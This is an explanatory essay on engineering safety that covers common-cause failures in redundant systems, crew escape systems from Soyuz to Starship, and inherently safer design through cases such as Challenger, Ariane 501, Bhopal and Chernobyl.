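If each generator had an independent 3 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of losing a given 12 of them together would be about 1 in 2 billion billion. That calculation did not apply at a plant where one wave could reach nearly all of the generators or their switchgear. The loss of outside power and the flood that disabled the backup were not independent either, because the earthquake caused both.

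Parts can share a location on a much smaller scale. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a United Airlines DC-10 whose tail engine exploded in July 1989. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, each with its own pumps and fluid, and engine fragments cut all three. Engineers had considered losing all three impossible, so the pilots had no training for it. They steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines, and more than half the people on board survived the crash landing.

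### Ariane's identical computers

Separating two units does not help if both contain the same mistake. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on June 4, 1996, had two identical units for measuring its position and motion. One was active, and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to a calculation left over from Ariane 4, which served no purpose after liftoff. About 37 seconds into the flight, the software tried to store a number related to horizontal speed in a space that could hold nothing above 32,767. The number was too big because Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit shut down for the same reason within about 72 milliseconds. The rocket's main computer then read the active unit's error message as flight data and swung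 the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned sharply and broke up.

The software shut each unit down because its specification required a shutdown after any error. This makes sense after a random hardware fault, since the other unit is probably healthy. The Inquiry Board blamed the Ariane program's culture of guarding only against random hardware failures. β was effectively 100% for this design error, so a hundred identical units would all have shut down. The board suggested the units could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's orientation instead of shutting down.

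### The booster joint's second seal

Two seals in the same joint also bend, heat up and cool down together. The Space Shuttle's solid rocket boosters were made of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had based the design on the Titan rocket, which used one ring per joint. NASA's selection officials praised the second ring as an innovation that increased reliability.

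Thiokol originally planned two different kinds of seal, one on the face of the joint and one around its bore. Its engineers expected this pair to provide better redundancy because different manufacturing tolerances affected each seal and the two responded differently during assembly. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that Thiokol later switched to two bore seals, partly to make the motor easier to assemble.

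A pressure test in 1977 showed that the joint opened slightly when the motor fired, although Thiokol had predicted that it would close. The movement pushed the first ring into a widening gap and could lift the metal away from the second. NASA still classed the joint as Criticality 1R in 1980, meaning it had a backup, but stated in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup above about 40% of the motor's maximum expected pressure. After further tests, NASA's Marshall center removed the R in December 1982. The joint no longer met the requirement that Shuttle systems survive a single failure, so managers approved a waiver in March 1983.

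Many people still believed the joint was redundant after the letter was removed. Glynn Lunney, a former Shuttle program manager, told the Presidential Commission that he had still expected the second seal to work except when the parts' dimensions combined badly. Some documents at Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint as 1R. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly (1985) warned his management in *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality* about a related joint in which the first ring had never sealed and the second had eroded.

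Cold was another shared stress, because it made both rings less springy. The engineers who debated the backup in 1982 and 1983 had considered only the shape of the joint. On the coldest earlier launch, with the joints at 53°F, hot gas got past a joint's first ring and marked the second. When NASA decided to launch Challenger, the joints were at about 31°F.

### Twenty-seven programs

Copies of a program share all its mistakes, so in the late 1970s computer scientists proposed having separate teams write different programs to the same specification. A voting device compares the programs' outputs and accepts the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

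Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program.

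The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates imply that two or more programs should have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Programs from different universities shared failures, so a common teacher did not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people into the same mistakes.

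Voting still made failures much less frequent. In Knight and Leveson's data, an average program failed on about 700 tests in a million. Across all possible groups of three programs, at least two of the three failed together on an average of about 37 tests in a million. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 19, although independent failures would have allowed a factor of more than 600. The experiment used one problem and short programs, mostly written by people with little professional experience, so other software could do better or worse. But the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the common mistakes.

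Cost has always limited the method, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because AI systems can now write programs cheaply. But if the same AI model writes every version, the versions may share even more mistakes. Safeguards built from similar AI models may also share mistakes.

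### How a spare can make things worse

In all four cases, a shared cause made the backup less useful than it seemed. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that a backup can also do harm. He wrote *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) about proposals to post more guards at American nuclear facilities after the September 11 attacks, but his objections also apply to machines.

His first objection is that added parts can interact with the existing ones in harmful ways. In an example that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes, Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures on an aircraft, such as fires, destroy the other engines too. Suppose that each engine fails on 1 flight in 1,000 and that the aircraft can fly on any one engine:

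| Engines | Aircraft lost per 10,000 flights |
|---|---|
| One | 10 |
| Two | 8 |
| Three | 12 |
| Four | 16 |

The beta-factor model leaves out this effect because it assumes that adding a unit adds no new shared causes of failure. Far fewer than 40% of real engine failures destroy another engine. Even so, at this failure rate a third engine makes the aircraft safer only if fewer than about 1 in 1,000 failures do. Sagan says Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for its 777.

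The booster joint had similar problems. To make room for a second O-ring, Thiokol lengthened part of the joint, which then bent more easily under pressure. The second ring also allowed technicians to check the seals by pumping air into the space between the rings. The air could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas, so the check probably made the first ring more likely to burn. Only one of the first nine flights had damage or gas leakage at these joints, but after NASA raised the pressure of the check in 1984, more than half of the missions did.

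A spare is also useless unless a person or device detects when to use it. In the 1989 Kegworth air crash, the crew of a twin-engine Boeing 737 shut down the good engine after the other failed. Downer points out that adding more monitoring equipment does not fully solve this, because engineers then need another part to determine which monitor is right. At some point they have to rely on a part that has no backup.

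Sagan's second objection is that people rely on someone else to do the checking. Guards, unlike pumps, usually know that they have backup. Suppose one inspector misses 1 fault in 100. Two equally careful inspectors would together miss 1 in 10,000, but if each relaxes and misses 1 in 10, the pair will miss 1 in 100, the same as the single inspector.

The third objection is that operators may use the extra safety to run the system harder, as drivers may go faster in a safer car. Sagan cites research concluding that childproof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents left the bottles within reach. That example is doubtful, because Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated in 2002 that the caps had reduced aspirin deaths among young children by about a third. People probably offset some of the extra safety, but not necessarily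 all of it.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is plausible, but not how often real guards behave that way. The evidence for harmful interactions among parts is stronger, since investigators have found them in actual accidents. Fuel melted at the Fermi 1 reactor in 1966 after a metal plate added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant flow.

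### Redundancy as proof

Downer has a different objection, about how engineers show that a system is reliable. The mathematician John von Neumann explained in 1956 how a machine could be more reliable than its parts if it compared the results of several identical components. Engineers later realized that redundancy also let them claim reliability they could never test.

By the 3-in-n rule, about 30,000 trials without a failure would support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for a single component. If two such components fail independently, both should fail together 1 time in 100 million. Proving this directly would take about 300 million trials of the pair. Engineers can avoid those trials by testing one component and squaring its failure rate, but only if the failures are independent, which 30,000 trials of single components can't confirm.

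In June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. It glided out of the ash, and the crew restarted the engines and landed in Jakarta. The chance of losing four engines on one flight had seemed so small that the industry taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The incident is a good reason to distrust very small probabilities that come from multiplication, but not a reason to remove engines. Having more engines than it needed had also let the 747 fly safely through many ordinary engine failures.

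### Reducing what the backups share

Engineers have several practical replies to these objections, most of which reduce β. One is physical separation. After the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, American regulators required plants to separate redundant safety cables, for example with fire barriers or 20 feet of clear space. After Fukushima, American plants bought portable pumps and generators and stored them away from the permanent equipment. Britain's nuclear regulator also demands complete separation between the systems that control a reactor and those that protect it, according to Risktec's *2020 Vision*. A fault in the controls should then leave the protection working.

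Separation has to include everything the backups depend on. The two generators that survived near Fukushima's damaged reactors were in another building and were cooled differently, but their switchgear was still where the flood could reach it.

Using different designs protects against a mistake by one designer. The Shuttle carried four main computers that ran the same flight software, and a fifth with backup software written by a different company. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 system that ran two different programs for the wing flaps and disconnected itself if their outputs differed, since the pilots could still land safely without it. On Swedish railways, a similar difference turned the signals red. Both systems could stop when this happened, but a rocket in flight cannot, so its designers also have to decide which computer to trust.

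Two designs have more parts to test and more procedures to learn, and people can still make the same mistake in both. Knight and Leveson recommended that software designers look for failures the designs are likely to share and design against them, as hardware designers do, instead of hoping that separate teams will think differently.

A third reply is to require single-failure tolerance, meaning that no single failure may lead to a catastrophe. Engineers can check a design against this requirement without first agreeing on a probability of failure, so they can find a weak point even when managers are convinced it will almost never fail. The booster joint did count as a weak point under NASA's rules, and it flew only because managers waived the requirement.

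Tolerating the failure of any single component should be a minimum requirement, because a system can meet it and still have no protection against a shared cause. Ariane's two units would have met it, since one could have taken over if a random fault had stopped the other. Reviewers should therefore also ask what a single flood, fire or software error could disable. Some parts cannot have a spare. NASA exempted the Shuttle's main structure, heat protection and pressure vessels from its redundancy requirement, so those parts had to be strong enough by themselves.

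### The lunar lander's elevator

SpaceX's lander for the Artemis Moon missions is a current example. Its crew will ride an elevator about 115 feet down to the surface. According to Spaceflight Now, NASA's Inspector General found in March 2026 that astronauts on the surface would have no other way back into the vehicle if the elevator failed. Blue Origin's competing lander has stairs, because its crew has to descend only about six feet.

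NASA requires the lander to tolerate at least one failure. SpaceX is building an elevator with redundant mechanisms, which should protect the crew if one motor fails. These mechanisms would help much less if the elevator jammed in its track, dust got into the moving parts or the whole lander tilted. Slopes near the lunar south pole reach 20 degrees, and NASA's limit for the lander's tilt is 8 degrees.

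Suppose the elevator has two drive mechanisms that each fail 1 time in 100, with 10% of failures shared. Both would fail about 1 time in 900, and a third identical mechanism would improve this only to about 1 in 1,000. Adding a simple hoist instead, even one that failed 1 time in 20, would reduce the chance of stranding the crew to about 1 in 18,000, provided nothing disabled it together with the elevator. A fairly unreliable backup can therefore improve safety more than another good copy if it works differently. NASA, which has no way to rescue a stranded crew, lists the elevator as a top risk and is working with SpaceX on another way in.

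NASA and SpaceX also disagree about whether the lander meets a requirement for manual control in every phase of flight. The Inspector General warned that if they do not settle this before the critical design review, automation could become the only way to land, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*. Adding computers that run the same landing software would not replace a pilot, because an error in that software could affect all of them at once.

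## Should crews have ejection seats or another means of escape?

Once a vehicle is breaking up, backup parts cannot save the crew, who can survive only if something carries them away from it. Most capsules have had an escape system that does this, and such systems have saved two Soyuz crews. The Space Shuttle had ejection seats on its first four flights and no means of escape during launch on the other 131. NASA, its astronauts and its critics argued about this lack of an escape system for most of the program.

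### How the systems work

An ejection seat is a rocket-powered seat for one person. A panel above it blows off, the seat fires through the opening, and the person separates from it and parachutes down. At high speed and altitude, the person also needs a pressure suit. Rob Tow's essay *The Cold Equation* describes two 1966 accidents involving Blackbirds, aircraft that flew at three times the speed of sound. In January, Bill Weaver's aircraft disintegrated around him before he could eject. He blacked out, but his suit and an automatic parachute saved him. The other crew member died. In July, both men got out of another Blackbird, but one drowned. Escape at that speed is possible, but far from assured. An encapsulated seat gives more protection by closing a shell around the person before the seat fires.

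An escape tower is a solid-fuel rocket mounted above the capsule. If the main rocket fails, even on the launch pad, the tower pulls the capsule and its crew clear, and they land under the usual parachutes. The main rocket drops the tower after a few minutes to save weight, and the capsule then relies on other engines to escape.

Crew Dragon, the SpaceX capsule that takes astronauts to the International Space Station, has eight escape engines built into its sides. They can push the capsule away from the rocket at any point on the way to orbit, but their propellant stays aboard for the whole mission.

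In a winged vehicle, designers can instead make the crew cabin detachable. Explosive charges cut it free, rockets push it clear and parachutes lower it. The American F-111 bomber had such a cockpit. Bailing out is much simpler, since the crew put on parachutes and jump from a hatch, but the vehicle has to be gliding slowly and under control.

| System | Who can escape | When it works |
|---|---|---|
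| Ejection seats | Anyone who has a seat | Parts of the climb and the later descent |
| Escape tower | Everyone | From the pad until the rocket drops the tower |
| Built-in capsule engines | Everyone | From the pad to orbit |
| Separable cabin | Everyone | Much of the climb and the later descent |
| Bailout | Everyone, one at a time | Slow, controlled gliding |

None of these helps during the hottest part of re-entry, when anyone who leaves the spacecraft also leaves its heat shield.

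### Two escapes and an explosion

On September 26, 1983, a Soyuz rocket caught fire on its pad in Kazakhstan about a minute and a half before liftoff. The fire burned through the control cables, so two controllers in separate rooms had to trigger the escape tower by radio. It pulled cosmonauts Vladimir Titov and Gennady Strekalov away seconds before the rocket exploded. They experienced at least 14 times the force of gravity, landed about four kilometers away, and survived with bruises.

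The second escape came on October 11, 2018, when a side booster struck the core of a Soyuz about two minutes after liftoff. The rocket had just dropped its escape tower, but smaller motors on the shroud around the capsule pulled it clear. Aleksey Ovchinin and Nick Hague landed safely and flew to the space station together five months later.

With two successes in two attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 22%, by the same kind of calculation that gives the 3-in-n rule. But the 1983 crew would almost certainly have died without the tower.

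Escape systems also contain rockets and explosives, which can go off at the wrong time. In December 1966, a launch team shut down an uncrewed Soyuz on its pad. About half an hour later the escape tower fired by itself and set the rocket alight, killing at least one person on the ground.

SpaceX lost a Crew Dragon in a similar way on April 20, 2019, while preparing to fire its escape engines in a ground test. The company found that oxidizer had leaked into the pipes carrying high-pressure helium. When the system pressurized, the helium drove the oxidizer into a titanium valve hard enough to ignite the titanium, and the capsule exploded. Nobody was aboard, but the same capsule had docked with the space station the month before.

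SpaceX replaced the valves with discs that stay sealed until the engines are needed. According to NASA OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026), Crew Dragon was certified in 2020 and had flown 12 crewed missions to the station by September 30, 2026. That record is too short to measure the remaining hazard. Dragon's escape propellant stays beside the crew for months, so it endangers them for much longer than an escape tower, which is a hazard for only minutes.

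### When an escape system is worth having

An escape system makes the crew safer if it saves more lives than it takes. Suppose a vehicle fails on 1 flight in 50, the crew escape from 80% of the failures, and the system itself kills the crew on 1 flight in 2,000. The chance of losing the crew is then:

(1/50 × 0.2) + 1/2,000 = 0.0045, or about 1 in 222

Without the system it would be 1 in 50, so the added hazard is well worth accepting. But suppose the crew have a chance to escape in only a tenth of failures, and succeed in 80% of those. They then survive 8% of all failures:

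(1/50 × 0.92) + 1/2,000 = 0.0189, or about 1 in 53

The equipment is just as reliable in the second case, but it is nearly useless because most accidents happen too fast or at the wrong point in the flight. Designers therefore need to know which failures are likely before they choose an escape system. The 80% figure also has to reflect the effects of the accident, since an explosion that destroys the vehicle may damage the parachutes.

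An escape system becomes less worthwhile as the vehicle gets safer. In the first case, the system would kill as many people as it saved if the vehicle failed only 1 time in 1,600. In the second case, it would do so at 1 failure in 160. Airliners crash so rarely that the explosive charges in ejection seats would probably kill more people than the seats saved, which is one reason airliners don't have them.

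A crew can also abandon a vehicle that would have landed safely. During the Shuttle's first launch, in 1981, a pressure wave from the boosters forced a flap at the tail far beyond its normal range. John Young, the commander, later said that if he had known, he would have flown to a safe altitude and ejected. He and Robert Crippen landed normally.

### The Shuttle's two seats

The Shuttle was a difficult vehicle to escape from. Its orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew, was attached to the side of a large fuel tank between two solid rocket boosters that nobody could shut down once they were lit. In 1971 its manufacturer, Rockwell, compared three ways of getting a crew out. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later published the figures:

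| System | Altitude limit (feet) | Speed limit (feet per second) | Weight (pounds) | Development cost (1971 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ejection seats | 60,000 | 2,000 | 1,760 | $10 million |
| Encapsulated seats | 100,000 | 3,000 | 5,200 | $7 million |
| Separable cabin | 100,000 | 8,000 or more | 14,000 | $292 million |

NASA chose open ejection seats like those in the Blackbird for the two-man crews of the first four Shuttle flights. It planned to resolve the unknowns during those flights and then declare the Shuttle operational.

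The ejection seats protected the crew well during descent, from about 100,000 feet down to landing. Rockwell had earlier estimated a ceiling of only 60,000 feet for open seats. NASA had also meant the seats for the early climb, but analysts found that an ejecting astronaut would pass through the exhaust of the boosters and main engines. The crew needed about 15 seconds to recognize a disaster, eject and get far enough away.

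The space shuttle's fifth flight, in November 1982, carried four people. The flight deck had room for only two ejection seats, and even a redesign would not have made room for enough seats for a full crew. NASA therefore flew without them. The Soviet Union had made a similar choice in 1964, when it left the ejection seat out of its Voskhod capsule to fit three cosmonauts.

From then on, NASA's policy was to rely on the boosters working. Engineers had considered a way to cut their thrust in an emergency, but the sudden change in load could break the orbiter, and strengthening it would have added 19,600 pounds. They also wrote software to separate the orbiter from the tank in about three seconds instead of 18. Later analysis showed that if the boosters were still firing, the orbiter would catch on its rear attachments and pitch violently, probably killing the crew. If two or three main engines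 failed early, the orbiter would come down in the sea, and NASA's safety panel thought the crew would probably not survive.

### Challenger and the bailout pole

The commission thought it highly unlikely that any of the escape systems it discussed would have saved the Challenger crew, because the accident developed quickly and without warning. Crippen, by then one of NASA's most experienced astronauts, told the commission the same thing.

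Tow argues more narrowly that Challenger's commander and pilot might just have survived if they had had the old ejection seats and pressure suits and had ejected at the first sign of trouble. The shuttle broke up at about twice the speed of sound and 46,000 to 48,000 feet, which was within the seats' operating range. He acknowledges that many things would have had to go right. The 15-second escape sequence is a serious problem for his argument, because the pilot's only recorded sign of alarm, "Uh-oh", came almost at the moment of breakup.

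The evidence for a separable cabin is better. Challenger's cabin came out of the breakup largely in one piece and fell for nearly three minutes before it hit the sea. In July 1986, the NASA physician and former astronaut Joseph Kerwin concluded that the crew had probably survived the breakup. Parachutes might have saved some of them, but the parachute system of a separable cabin would also have had to survive the forces of the breakup.

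The commission considered three ways for crews to escape on later flights. A separable cabin was the only one that might work while the boosters were firing, but fitting one to the existing orbiters could add 30,000 pounds of weight. Small rockets could pull the astronauts out one by one, or the astronauts could jump without them. Young preferred the rockets because they might work with the vehicle only partly under control, but his fellow astronaut Paul Weitz distrusted the extra complexity and favored jumping. The commission recommended that crews at least be able to escape during controlled gliding flight.

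NASA chose bailout. Wind tunnel tests had shown that an astronaut who simply jumped would hit the wing or tail, so engineers installed a curved telescopic pole that extended from the side hatch. Each astronaut would hook on to it, slide off the end below the wing and open a parachute. The pole was ready when flights resumed in September 1988, and no crew ever had to use it. It worked only below about 30,000 feet, but it gave the crew an alternative to landing in the sea.

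George Rodney, who ran NASA's new safety organization after Challenger, refused to demand a more ambitious escape system for the Shuttle. AVweb's *Martin's SeaMaster May Be The Reason*, by a former colleague, explains that Rodney had once insisted on ejection seats for the SeaMaster flying boat. He believed the cost and delay had helped get it canceled, and he was sure a similar change would end the Shuttle program. His fear was reasonable, but a safety chief who assumes that the program must continue has already largely decided that its risks are acceptable.

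### The argument after Columbia

NASA returned to the subject in 2001 with a $5 million study, but had added no new escape system by the time Columbia broke up during re-entry on February 1, 2003. The Los Angeles Times article *Some Astronauts Want Shuttle Escape System* describes the debate that followed. Robert "Hoot" Gibson, a former chief astronaut, said NASA had to install an escape system. Michael Coats, another former astronaut, said crews deserved "a fighting chance". Charles Bolden, who had flown on the Shuttle four times, replied that NASA had already assessed the idea thoroughly and found it wouldn't work. Norm Thagard thought the cost was prohibitive and the benefit uncertain.

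Weight was a problem, but finding room for the seats was harder. Rockwell's figures come to 880 pounds per seat, so seven would have weighed about 6,200 pounds, roughly a tenth of the 65,000 pounds of cargo the Shuttle was designed to lift. Don Nelson, a former NASA engineer, proposed ejectable canisters weighing 3,600 pounds in total and wanted to offset the weight by removing the two pilots, their seats and their controls. Bolden said that NASA had studied automated flight and concluded that it would make the Shuttle less safe.

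Nelson put the price at $1.2 billion for each orbiter, or $3.6 billion for the three that were left. Gibson expected one or two more crews to die if the Shuttle flew for another 20 years. If there were two accidents and the canisters saved half of the 14 people aboard, each life saved would have cost about $500 million. American regulators at the time valued preventing a death at several million dollars. Supporters could answer that NASA owed more to people it had put in danger, but the same money could have paid for much of a new vehicle designed for escape from the start.

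The strongest objection to ejection seats was that they would help in few accidents. Columbia broke up at roughly 200,000 feet and about 18 times the speed of sound, much too high and fast for any seat and at twice the altitude limit of Rockwell's cabin. Seats could have helped after a fire or a loss of control late in the descent, and the first four crews had them for that reason. But they would have protected crews mainly against accidents the Shuttle had never had.

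Giving ejection seats to only some of the crew also raises a moral problem. Tow says that if Challenger's commander and pilot had had them, they would have had to abandon five people to use them, probably before they could be certain that the vehicle was lost. The Space Review's *STS-5 and the impact of Apollo-era decision-making*, an opinion piece, condemns NASA for removing the two seats instead of adding more. Removing them made the crew equal only by leaving everyone without a seat, when two survivors would have been better than none. An astronaut in the cabin below could reasonably agree before a flight that only the pilots would have seats, as long as NASA did not use those seats as a reason to accept more risk for everyone else.

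Some current astronauts had said in a poll that they accepted the danger. Gibson thought their wish to fly had influenced their answers and that retired astronauts could judge better. He may have been right, although retired astronauts would not lose a flight if the Shuttle were grounded.

Richard Blomberg, who had chaired NASA's independent safety panel, asked why the Shuttle should be exempt when a new NASA standard required an escape system on every new crewed vehicle. The best answer is that adding an escape system to a finished vehicle costs more and achieves less than designing one in from the start. A separable cabin would have added 14,000 pounds to the original design but perhaps 30,000 to a finished orbiter. NASA's real chance to include one was in 1971, when it would have cost $292 million, about 6% of the Shuttle's planned development budget. Even then, the cabin would probably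 have needed a way to cut the boosters' thrust. The two together would have taken up about half of the cargo capacity, so the Shuttle could hardly have had good escape options and still been a cargo carrier.

NASA never added another escape system. It retired the Shuttle in 2011 and went back to capsules.

### Can enough flights replace an escape system?

SpaceX's Starship has neither an escape tower nor a separate capsule. A crew launching on it would sit in the upper stage with more than a thousand tonnes of propellant. The upper stage might be able to fly away from a failing booster, but when full it weighs about as much as its engines can lift, so it would accelerate slowly. If the upper stage failed, the crew would have no means of escape.

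Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in 2020 that Starship would probably fly hundreds of satellite missions before it carried people. Those flights would let engineers find faults with nobody aboard, as Falcon 9 flights have. If the vehicle became reliable enough, leaving out an escape system would be safer, as it is for airliners.

To be as safe as the first vehicle in the calculation above, a Starship with no escape system would have to fail no more than once in 222 flights. By the 3-in-n rule, showing this would take about 670 flights in a row without a failure. It would take about 4,800 to show that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,600, the point at which an escape system stops helping. Engineers could need fewer flights if they also had good evidence about particular parts, but a few dozen would probably still not be enough.

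Starship made its 15th test flight in November 2026. The launch tower caught the returning upper stage for the first time, but SpaceX lost the booster (Dinner, 2026, *Relive Starship's historic Flight 15 with our best photos from launch*). The current version first flew in May, on the 12th flight, so earlier flights are weaker evidence about it. A crewed version would also differ from the current one.

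Automatic checks can prevent some launch accidents. In July, four of the 33 engines on Starship's booster failed to ignite, and the computer shut down the rest before the rocket left the pad, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX Starship aborts launch at last minute* (2026). But such a check can't help after liftoff, and some earlier Starships exploded in flight. Starship also has to restart its engines to land, whereas a capsule needs only its parachutes.

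NASA plans to launch its Moon crews in the Orion capsule, which has an escape tower, rather than on Starship. The crews will then board a lander in space (CBS News, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*). Escape is a more pressing issue for private passengers. In May, SpaceX announced that Chun Wang, a cryptocurrency billionaire, would lead a Starship flight past Mars (Artvoice, *SpaceX Starship Launch Scrubbed At Last Second*, 2026).

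### Stranded on the Moon

Orion's escape tower cannot help astronauts on the lunar surface. The lander is their only way back to orbit, and Orion cannot land to fetch them. NASA's Inspector General reported in March 2026 that the agency had "ruled out" a rescue capability for the early crewed missions, according to Daleo in *Watchdog*. If the lander is disabled on the Moon or cannot dock on its return, "the crew will be lost" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Musk and Bezos Moon Landers Could Leave Artemis Astronauts Stranded*).

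Apollo crews accepted the same danger. Futurism's *NASA Has No Plan to Rescue Lunar Astronauts in Case of Emergency* recalls that in July 1969 a White House speechwriter drafted an address for President Nixon to read if Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin could not leave the Moon. Apollo crews did have some protection on the way there. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, the crew survived by using their undamaged lunar lander as a lifeboat. If Starship is the chosen lander for Artemis, NASA now plans for it to meet Orion near Earth and carry it towards the Moon, which might give crews a similar refuge for part of the journey.

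A rescue would need a second lander, already fueled and close enough to arrive before the crew's air ran out. The Canadian space analyst Brian Hurley has proposed placing a stocked spare on the surface before the first crew arrives, at a cost of $3 billion to $5 billion, according to UNIAN's *Астронавтов могут оставить на Луне без шансов на спасение*. Two astronauts will land while two stay in Orion, according to Beckinger's *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions* (2026). If the landing pair's risk of dying equaled NASA's 1 in 40 threshold for lunar operations, a spare that prevented all of those deaths would save an average of one life per 20 landings. In practice it would save fewer, because it could not help a crew who had crashed or could not reach it. The spare would be much better value if a later crew could use it as their own lander.

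A cheaper improvement would be to rehearse the lander's whole return, from the surface to docking, without a crew. NASA requires each company to land without a crew first, but when the Inspector General reported, neither had to demonstrate the full return. Starship only had to lift off and fire its engines, while Blue Origin's lander had to reach orbit, according to SpacePolicyOnline. The test landers could also leave out life support and airlocks, and Starship could leave out its elevator. NASA officials said they had weighed risk, cost and schedule in leaving out life support. But with no rescue available, the crew's survival depends on the trip back to Orion, and a full rehearsal could reveal a fault before a crew was aboard.

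NASA agreed to extend its analyses of how a crew might survive after the immediate emergency. Extra air and power would give stranded astronauts time to repair the lander or wait for another. In November 2026, NASA was still developing both companies' landers for 2028 and had not chosen which would go first. Having two designs helps NASA keep to its schedule if one is delayed, but the second lander could help a stranded crew only if it were ready to fly while they were still alive.

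## Can a hazard be removed by design instead of guarded against?

Spare pumps and escape towers leave the original hazard in place. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz urged companies to eliminate hazards where feasible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012). He gave a lecture on the idea, called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", in 1977, three years after hot cyclohexane escaped from a temporary pipe at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, and exploded, killing 28 people.

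### Four ways to have less of a hazard

Engineers usually sum up inherently safer design in four principles: keep less of a dangerous material (minimize), replace it with a safer one (substitute), use it in a milder form (moderate), and build a plant with fewer parts that can go wrong (simplify). AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* gives dynamite as an early example. In 1867 Alfred Nobel moderated nitroglycerine by soaking it into an inert solid, which made it safer to handle.

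The standard example for minimizing is the disaster at Bhopal, India, in December 1984. Water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant, and the heat of the reaction drove out a cloud of poisonous gas. Hoff (2023), in *Application of Inherently Safe Principles to Projects*, gives estimates of 4,000 to 20,000 deaths. The refrigeration unit for keeping the tank cool was off, the flare for burning escaping gas was out of service, and the scrubber could not neutralize so much gas.

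Methyl isocyanate was an intermediate that the plant made in one step and used up in a later one, so storing it was only a convenience. Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* argues that if the plant had used it as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank. The hundred-ton figure is too high, since a tank of the size Hoff gives holds about 65 tonnes and roughly 40 escaped. Even so, the leak would have been thousands of times smaller, and the plant could have made just as much pesticide.

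Substitution would have been less satisfactory at Bhopal. Chemists can make the same pesticide without methyl isocyanate by combining the ingredients in a different order, but one of those ingredients is phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War.

A tank of toxic liquid also shows how inherent, passive and active safety differ. A scrubber is active protection because it needs pumps, power and somebody to keep it working. A concrete wall around the tank is passive because it holds a spill without any of these. Doing without the tank is inherent safety, which doesn't depend on a scrubber that can be out of service or a wall that can crack. But a design is inherently safe only with respect to a particular hazard, and a plant with no toxic tank may still hold large amounts of flammable solvent.

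### Why some reactors lose power as they heat up

A power reactor inevitably produces fission products, but designers can choose how its chain reaction responds to heat. Each uranium nucleus that splits releases two or three neutrons. Power stays steady when, on average, exactly one of those neutrons splits another nucleus. Reactivity measures how far the reactor is from that balance. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative.

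Heat changes a reactor's reactivity, an effect called reactivity feedback. *“Advanced” Isn’t Always Better* (Lyman, 2021) explains why this feedback is mostly negative in ordinary water-cooled reactors. As the fuel heats up, its uranium-238 almost instantly absorbs more neutrons without splitting. The cooling water also slows neutrons down, which makes them much more likely to split uranium-235. Hot water is less dense, and steam is much less dense, so fewer neutrons slow down and the power drops. If such a reactor overheats, the chain reaction weakens by itself, although decay heat continues.

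Negative feedback is closer to passive safety than to inherent safety because the fuel and its decay heat are still there, although reactor engineers often call it inherent. It is more dependable than most passive equipment, because it comes from the fuel and coolant themselves and nobody can switch it off.

### Chernobyl

The Soviet reactors at Chernobyl used blocks of graphite to slow the neutrons. Water piped through the graphite carried away heat and absorbed some neutrons. When the water boiled, the graphite went on slowing neutrons while the steam absorbed fewer of them, so reactivity rose. More power made more steam, which made more power. The negative feedback from the hot fuel outweighed this effect only at high power.

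On April 26, 1986, the operators of Reactor 4 were testing whether its turbine could run the cooling pumps as it spun down, until the emergency diesel generators took over. They planned to start the test with the reactor producing at least 700 MW of heat, but the power fell almost to zero, and xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the fuel. The operators pulled out nearly all the control rods to compensate and raised the power to 200 MW, about 6% of full power.

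The test began at 1:23 a.m. The pumps slowed with the turbine, more water turned to steam, and the steam added reactivity. Thirty-six seconds later, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The control rods had graphite sections at their lower ends, which pushed neutron-absorbing water out of the bottom of the core as the rods moved in. The shutdown system therefore added reactivity before it could remove any. Within seconds the power reached perhaps 100 times its normal maximum, and explosions destroyed the reactor.

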